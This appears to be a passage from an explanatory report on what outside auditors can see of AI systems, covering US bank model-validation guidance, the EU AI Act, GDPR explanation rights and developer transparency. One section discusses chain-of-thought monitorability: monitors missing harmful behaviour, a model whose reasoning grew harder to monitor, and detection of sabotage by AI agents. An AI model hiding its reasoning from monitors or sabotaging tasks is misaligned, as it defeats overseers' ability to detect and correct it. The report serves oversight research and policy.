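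Over-reliance is especially hard to report, because a doctor who knew an answer was wrong would probably not have accepted it. The physicians who switched to CORA's wrong answers presumably thought they were correcting themselves. Firms have the same difficulty describing their own knowledge. The 77% that relied on deep technical understanding of their in-house systems were rating their own understanding, and a firm that misunderstands its model could give the same answer in good faith.

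## Laws, supervisory rules and disclosures: what an auditor is entitled to see

To check how well a firm understands its AI system, an outsider needs access to more than the system's answers. As of December 2026, American bank guidance gives the financial analyst no right to that access, and the parts of the European Union's AI Act that already apply give the surgeon none. Bank examiners can ask for more, and developers show some of their most closely held material to a few outside evaluators.

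### Four levels of access

| Access | What the auditor can do | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Querying the system | Ask questions, change a detail and compare the answers | Is the answer right? |
| Logs and instructions | Read what the system retrieved, which tools it ran and what the companies told it to do | Which documents did the system use this time? |
| Weights | Trace internal steps and keep an exact copy | What steps led from the question to the answer? |
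| Training data and development records | Search the corpus and read how the developer trained and tested the model | Which data taught the model this? |

The surgeon has only the first level. Her hospital could get the second if its contract with the app company provides for it. With a closed model, the developer normally keeps the other two to itself.

Some questions require two kinds of access. The gradient methods described earlier need the corpus as well as the weights. To trace the model's internal steps, an auditor needs the weights and a log of the exact text the model received, including the retrieved trials and hidden instructions.

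Training data shapes a model's weights, but the same data can produce different models. Suppose the earlier model, which uses a single weight to predict the numbers 2, 4 and 9, starts with that weight at 0 and is trained on each number once, moving the weight halfway towards the number each time. In the order 2, 4, 9, the weight moves to 1, then 2.5, then 5.75. In the order 9, 4, 2, it moves to 4.5, then 4.25, then 3.125. An auditor who had only the three numbers could not tell which of the two models the developer had built.

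Small steps and repeated passes would bring both results close to the mean of 5, so order matters less in practice than in this example. But the collected corpus still leaves out other influences on the model, including the attempts it learns from in reinforcement learning and the system that scored them. After training, the instructions and the document search change the answers again, so an auditor could not tell even from a complete corpus why the assistant left out the warning.

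Development records fill part of this gap because they can show the order of training, the scoring rules and the tests the model failed. But an auditor needs the training corpus itself to settle some questions, such as whether it contained patients' records or questions from a medical exam on which the developer advertises a high score.

### Model validation in American banks

Banks have audited their statistical models for years under guidance from their regulators. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a new version of that guidance. The Federal Reserve calls it SR 26-2 and the OCC calls it Bulletin 2026-13.

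The text, in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, defines validation as an evaluation of whether a model performs as expected, including its reliability and its limitations. It has three parts:

- Conceptual soundness concerns the design of the model, including its assumptions and the choice of data.
- Outcomes analysis compares the model's predictions with what later happened.
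- Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still works as customers, products and markets change.

The regulators also want "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent of the developers and have enough standing in the bank to get a model changed.

Outcomes analysis works even on a model that nobody can interpret. Suppose a credit model gives each of 2,000 borrowers a 5% risk of default. The bank should expect about 100 defaults, and if defaults are independent, chance would rarely move the count by more than about 20. If 160 borrowers default, either the model is wrong or something such as a recession has affected them all at once. According to the guidance, interpretability measures or a comparison with other models may be more practical for some models than a review of the theory behind them.

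This test is harder to apply to written answers. A loan is eventually repaid or not, but no later event shows whether a sentence about Amazon's operating margin used the right year, so someone has to check the filing.

Banks often buy models from vendors. The regulators acknowledge that a vendor may withhold the code, data or methodology because these can be proprietary. They still consider it sound practice for the bank to understand the model's design, development data and performance, and to have someone inside or outside the bank validate it. But the guidance is addressed to banks and gives them no right to information from the vendor. If the vendor refuses to share it, the bank can test the outputs, restrict how staff use the model or buy another one.

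The new guidance replaced a 2011 version that banks knew as SR 11-7. The OCC also withdrew a handbook for examiners, a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring and a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026). The regulators expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. The guidance is explicitly not enforceable. A bank will not face supervisory criticism just for ignoring it, but regulators can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

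A footnote in the guidance excludes generative AI (which includes the language models discussed here) and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a conventional model that estimates a loan applicant's risk of default at 60%, but not the assistant that writes an analyst's report.

The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that these tools are still subject to supervision, because banks' general risk management duties apply to them. But those duties don't specify what a validator should be able to see. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complained that bankers would have to sort out many of the concerns about AI themselves.

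### What followed the exclusion

In April, the OCC wrote that the three agencies planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". Such requests create no rules but often come before them. The agencies were still planning the request in June, according to CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, and there was no public sign of it by early December. The FDIC has issued a different request, about how it examines banks' information technology. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that this request mentions agentic AI, but it is about technology risk, not model validation.

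The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with Bulletin 2026-54, a framework for its own examiners that covers generative and agentic AI. (Its title uses "Super Intelligence", the OCC's new term for artificial intelligence.) Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists seven factors that examiners may use to place a system in one of four risk tiers: the consequences of its decisions, whether they can be reversed, the impact on customers or finances, autonomy, the sensitivity of the data, explainability and provenance.

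Two of the factors, explainability and provenance, bear directly on tracing an answer. Explainability includes the ability to trace outputs, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*. Provenance, however, concerns where the system came from, such as whether the bank built or bought the model, rather than where a particular claim came from. A bank could fully document its assistant's provenance and still not know where the assistant got a profit figure.

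The framework does address two problems that component tests miss. Validating a system once may not be enough, because updates, new instructions or a vendor's changes can alter its behaviour. Examiners may also look at nested suppliers, where a vendor has built its product on another company's model. The bank remains accountable for the result even if it has no contract with that company.

The framework creates no new requirements either, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. Its tiers could also understate the risk of the analyst's assistant. In the OCC's example, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. That ranking is reasonable if someone checks the drafts, and OCC examiners may consider whether reviewers have the expertise, information, time and authority to reject an output.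 By that standard, an analyst who can't find the source of a figure lacks the information she needs to review it effectively.

Examiners have been asking similar questions without waiting for new rules. In October, the three agencies were asking banks whether they could track and audit AI agents' decisions, according to unnamed sources in Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). The umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, has also published questions and risk tiers for their examiners, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

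The federal agencies are moving towards lighter guidance on vendors. The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* describes a proposal, open for comment until 16 November, to replace the 2023 guidance on banks' vendors, which the agencies believe banks have applied too broadly. Banks would match their checks to the risk of each vendor and could accept some remaining risk where reducing it is impractical. This may spare banks long reviews of low-risk vendors, such as a cafeteria contractor, but it could also make it easier for a bank to accept a vendor's refusal to show its logs.

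An examiner can ask a bank for its records, but the bank can hand over only what it has kept or what its vendor has given it. National Law Review advises banks to keep enough evidence to reconstruct important outputs, including the inputs, sources, tool calls, approvals and system changes. Those records would be more useful to an auditor than a general description of the model.

### What the EU's AI Act requires in December 2026

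The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview of the law, says the Act is needed partly because it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision. The duties that deal with this problem most directly do not apply yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The dates below come from Mondaq's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* and Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026).

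| Duty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Support staff in learning about AI | Applies since 2 February 2025 |
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
| Mark generated text, images, audio and video so that machines can detect them | Applies since 2 August 2026, and since 2 December 2026 for systems that were already on the market |
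| High-risk duties for listed uses, such as credit scoring | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

Companies that break the transparency rules that now apply can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the disclosures these rules require would not tell the surgeon which trial the dose came from. They would tell her that she is using an AI system, which she already knows, and a machine-readable mark would show that a program generated the paragraph.

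The postponed duties would give an auditor more to examine. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically, companies must keep these logs for at least six months, and the provider must explain the system's capabilities and limits to the organisations that use it. If a hospital's assistant counted as high-risk, the hospital could then investigate a wrong dose months later. That classification depends largely on whether the law treats the product as a medical device or as a general reference tool. But the logs would not have to show which passage supported which sentence.

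Article 86 of the Act gives people affected by a decision a separate right to ask the organisation that used the AI system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. In the 2024 text, this right covers only the listed uses, so it would help a rejected loan applicant but not, in most cases, a patient whose doctor used an AI medical device. It is less clear when people can start using this right. The article is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, but it applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, so it may have little effect until the rules for those systems apply.

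### When a human signs the decision

Europeans can also rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It protects people against significant decisions "based solely on automated processing" and entitles them to meaningful information about the logic behind those decisions.

In most clinical cases a doctor formally makes the decision. Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, a news article in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, writes that this human oversight is meant to protect patients but may weaken their claim to an explanation, because the decision may no longer count as purely automated.

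Ankolekar gives the example of a program that flags a nodule on a lung scan and shows the radiologist a heat map and an 87% probability of cancer. If software alone had ordered the biopsy, the patient would have a good claim to learn the logic behind the order. The claim is weaker because the radiologist signs the order, even though she may have accepted the program's conclusion without being able to explain how the program reached it. She can explain her own reasons, but if she deferred to the program, they may only repeat its output. Ankolekar cites a mammogram study in which wrong AI suggestions made radiologists at every level of experience more likely to make the wrong diagnosis.

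The paradox may be less severe than this suggests. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. Human approval therefore doesn't always defeat a claim that a decision was automated. It is unclear whether a court would treat a doctor who relies heavily on a cancer probability the same way, and doctors usually have more evidence of their own than loan officers do.

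Neither law specifies what makes an explanation of a medical decision meaningful. Ankolekar suggests that patients need to know what the system recommends, how confident it is, its main limitations and the alternatives. This seems right for a patient choosing a treatment, but a hospital could supply all four without knowing where the recommendation came from. Even a well-designed right to explanation is therefore a poor substitute for an audit.

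### What developers publish

The AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and California requires one too. OpenAI's Californian summary, described earlier, identifies no particular source. Even with a list of websites, the surgeon could not tell which edition of a guideline the model was trained on.

Developers' openness varies widely. In the 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard led by Stanford researchers, the average company scored about 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. The index had added criteria and companies, so the fall may partly reflect a harder test.

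Disclosures about written reasoning are more detailed. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) scored 21 things a developer could report, selected five, and compared these with what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October.

| Indicator | What the developer would provide | What the three companies do |
|---|---|---|
| Outside access | Raw reasoning and relevant details of the model's design, for vetted parties | Limited sharing, on terms agreed case by case |
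| Naturalness | A score from 0 to 4 for how easily a person can follow the reasoning | All report some evidence, but only Google DeepMind uses a score like this one |
| Faithfulness | Results from several kinds of test | Anthropic and OpenAI report different tests, and Google DeepMind has no regular report |
| Detection | The share of harmful behaviour that a monitor misses | All report results, from different tests |
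| Uplift | How much better a monitor does when it can read the reasoning | All report results, from different tests |

No company reports all five indicators, but each has been reported by at least one, so all five can be disclosed. The figures come mostly from private tests that outsiders can't easily repeat, and companies are hard to compare because their methods differ.

Davies and Bearman want several faithfulness tests because each detects a different fault. Besides hint tests and edits to the reasoning, they propose a test that rewords the reasoning while keeping its apparent meaning. If the model then does worse at the task, the exact wording carried information that a reader would not see.

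Details of a model's design matter because even a complete record of its written reasoning may cover less and less of its actual reasoning. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than its earlier models' reasoning, and that the model could do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Press reports attributed this to a design that lets the model do more of its reasoning internally, which OpenAI has not categorically confirmed. Davies and Bearman hope that, with disclosure, a decline in how well a model can be monitored will hurt the company's reputation. But reputation alone was not enough in this case, since OpenAI disclosed the decline, drew criticism and released the model anyway.

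These reports are also about catching dangerous behaviour, such as sabotage by an AI agent, not about whether the reasoning behind a particular dose is accurate.

### How strong the reasons for secrecy are

Developers have good reasons to withhold some things, but the reasons differ from one component to the next. Trade secrecy is a serious argument against publishing a model's raw reasoning, because a competitor could train a weaker model on it and cheaply copy an expensive ability. The argument is weak when a hospital wants to see which passages the search supplied for one of its own surgeons' questions, since a competitor could learn little from them.

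Privacy protects patients whose details appear in other users' conversations or in the training data. It would justify refusing to publish a service's logs, but not refusing to give a hospital the logs of its own staff, because the hospital already holds the records of the patients in those logs and has a duty to protect them.

The security argument is strongest for the weights, because nobody can take them back after a leak. It also has some force for reasoning, which may contain dangerous information that the model leaves out of its final answer. Anthropic has warned that information about a model's architecture carries a high risk of accidental leaks. The argument applies to some instructions, since a precise description of a filter could help someone evade it, but hardly to an instruction to keep caveats brief. Anthropic already publishes some of its instructions.

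So the hospital's most useful request is for the logs and instructions behind its own answers, and that request is also among the hardest to refuse on these grounds. Requests for the weights or the whole corpus are easier to refuse, and a hospital could do little with either.

### Access through vetted third parties

Developers can show their most sensitive material to a few outsiders under agreed conditions. Davies and Bearman propose access for evaluators who work inside the company, independent verification organisations, governments and accredited researchers. In a pilot assessment by METR, a non-profit evaluator, the participating developers shared internal models and the models' raw reasoning under agreed terms. Google DeepMind says it may grant access to raw reasoning when this is proportionate to a specific purpose. Anthropic would generally seek to share details of a model's architecture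 with evaluators when those details are highly relevant to a risk assessment.

European courts use a similar compromise for individual claims. In a 2025 case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice held that a company citing trade secrets to refuse an explanation must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest against the applicant's.

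A vetted auditor of the surgeon's AI assistant might ask it a thousand dosing questions, read the full logs, edit the guidelines it retrieves to see which answers change, and give the hospital an error rate and a list of typical faults. The hospital would learn what it needs without seeing the weights or the raw reasoning.

The hospital would still have to trust the auditor, as investors do when they rely on audited accounts. That is harder when the developer chooses the evaluator, sets the terms and can end the arrangement. METR's pilot also concerned the risks of the most advanced models, and its methods may not suit a hospital's questions about blood thinners. The findings would describe the assistant on the day of the test, so the hospital would need notice of later changes and the right to a new test. Because no single company sees the whole system, the auditor would need the app company's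 instructions and the search supplier's logs as well as the model developer's consent.
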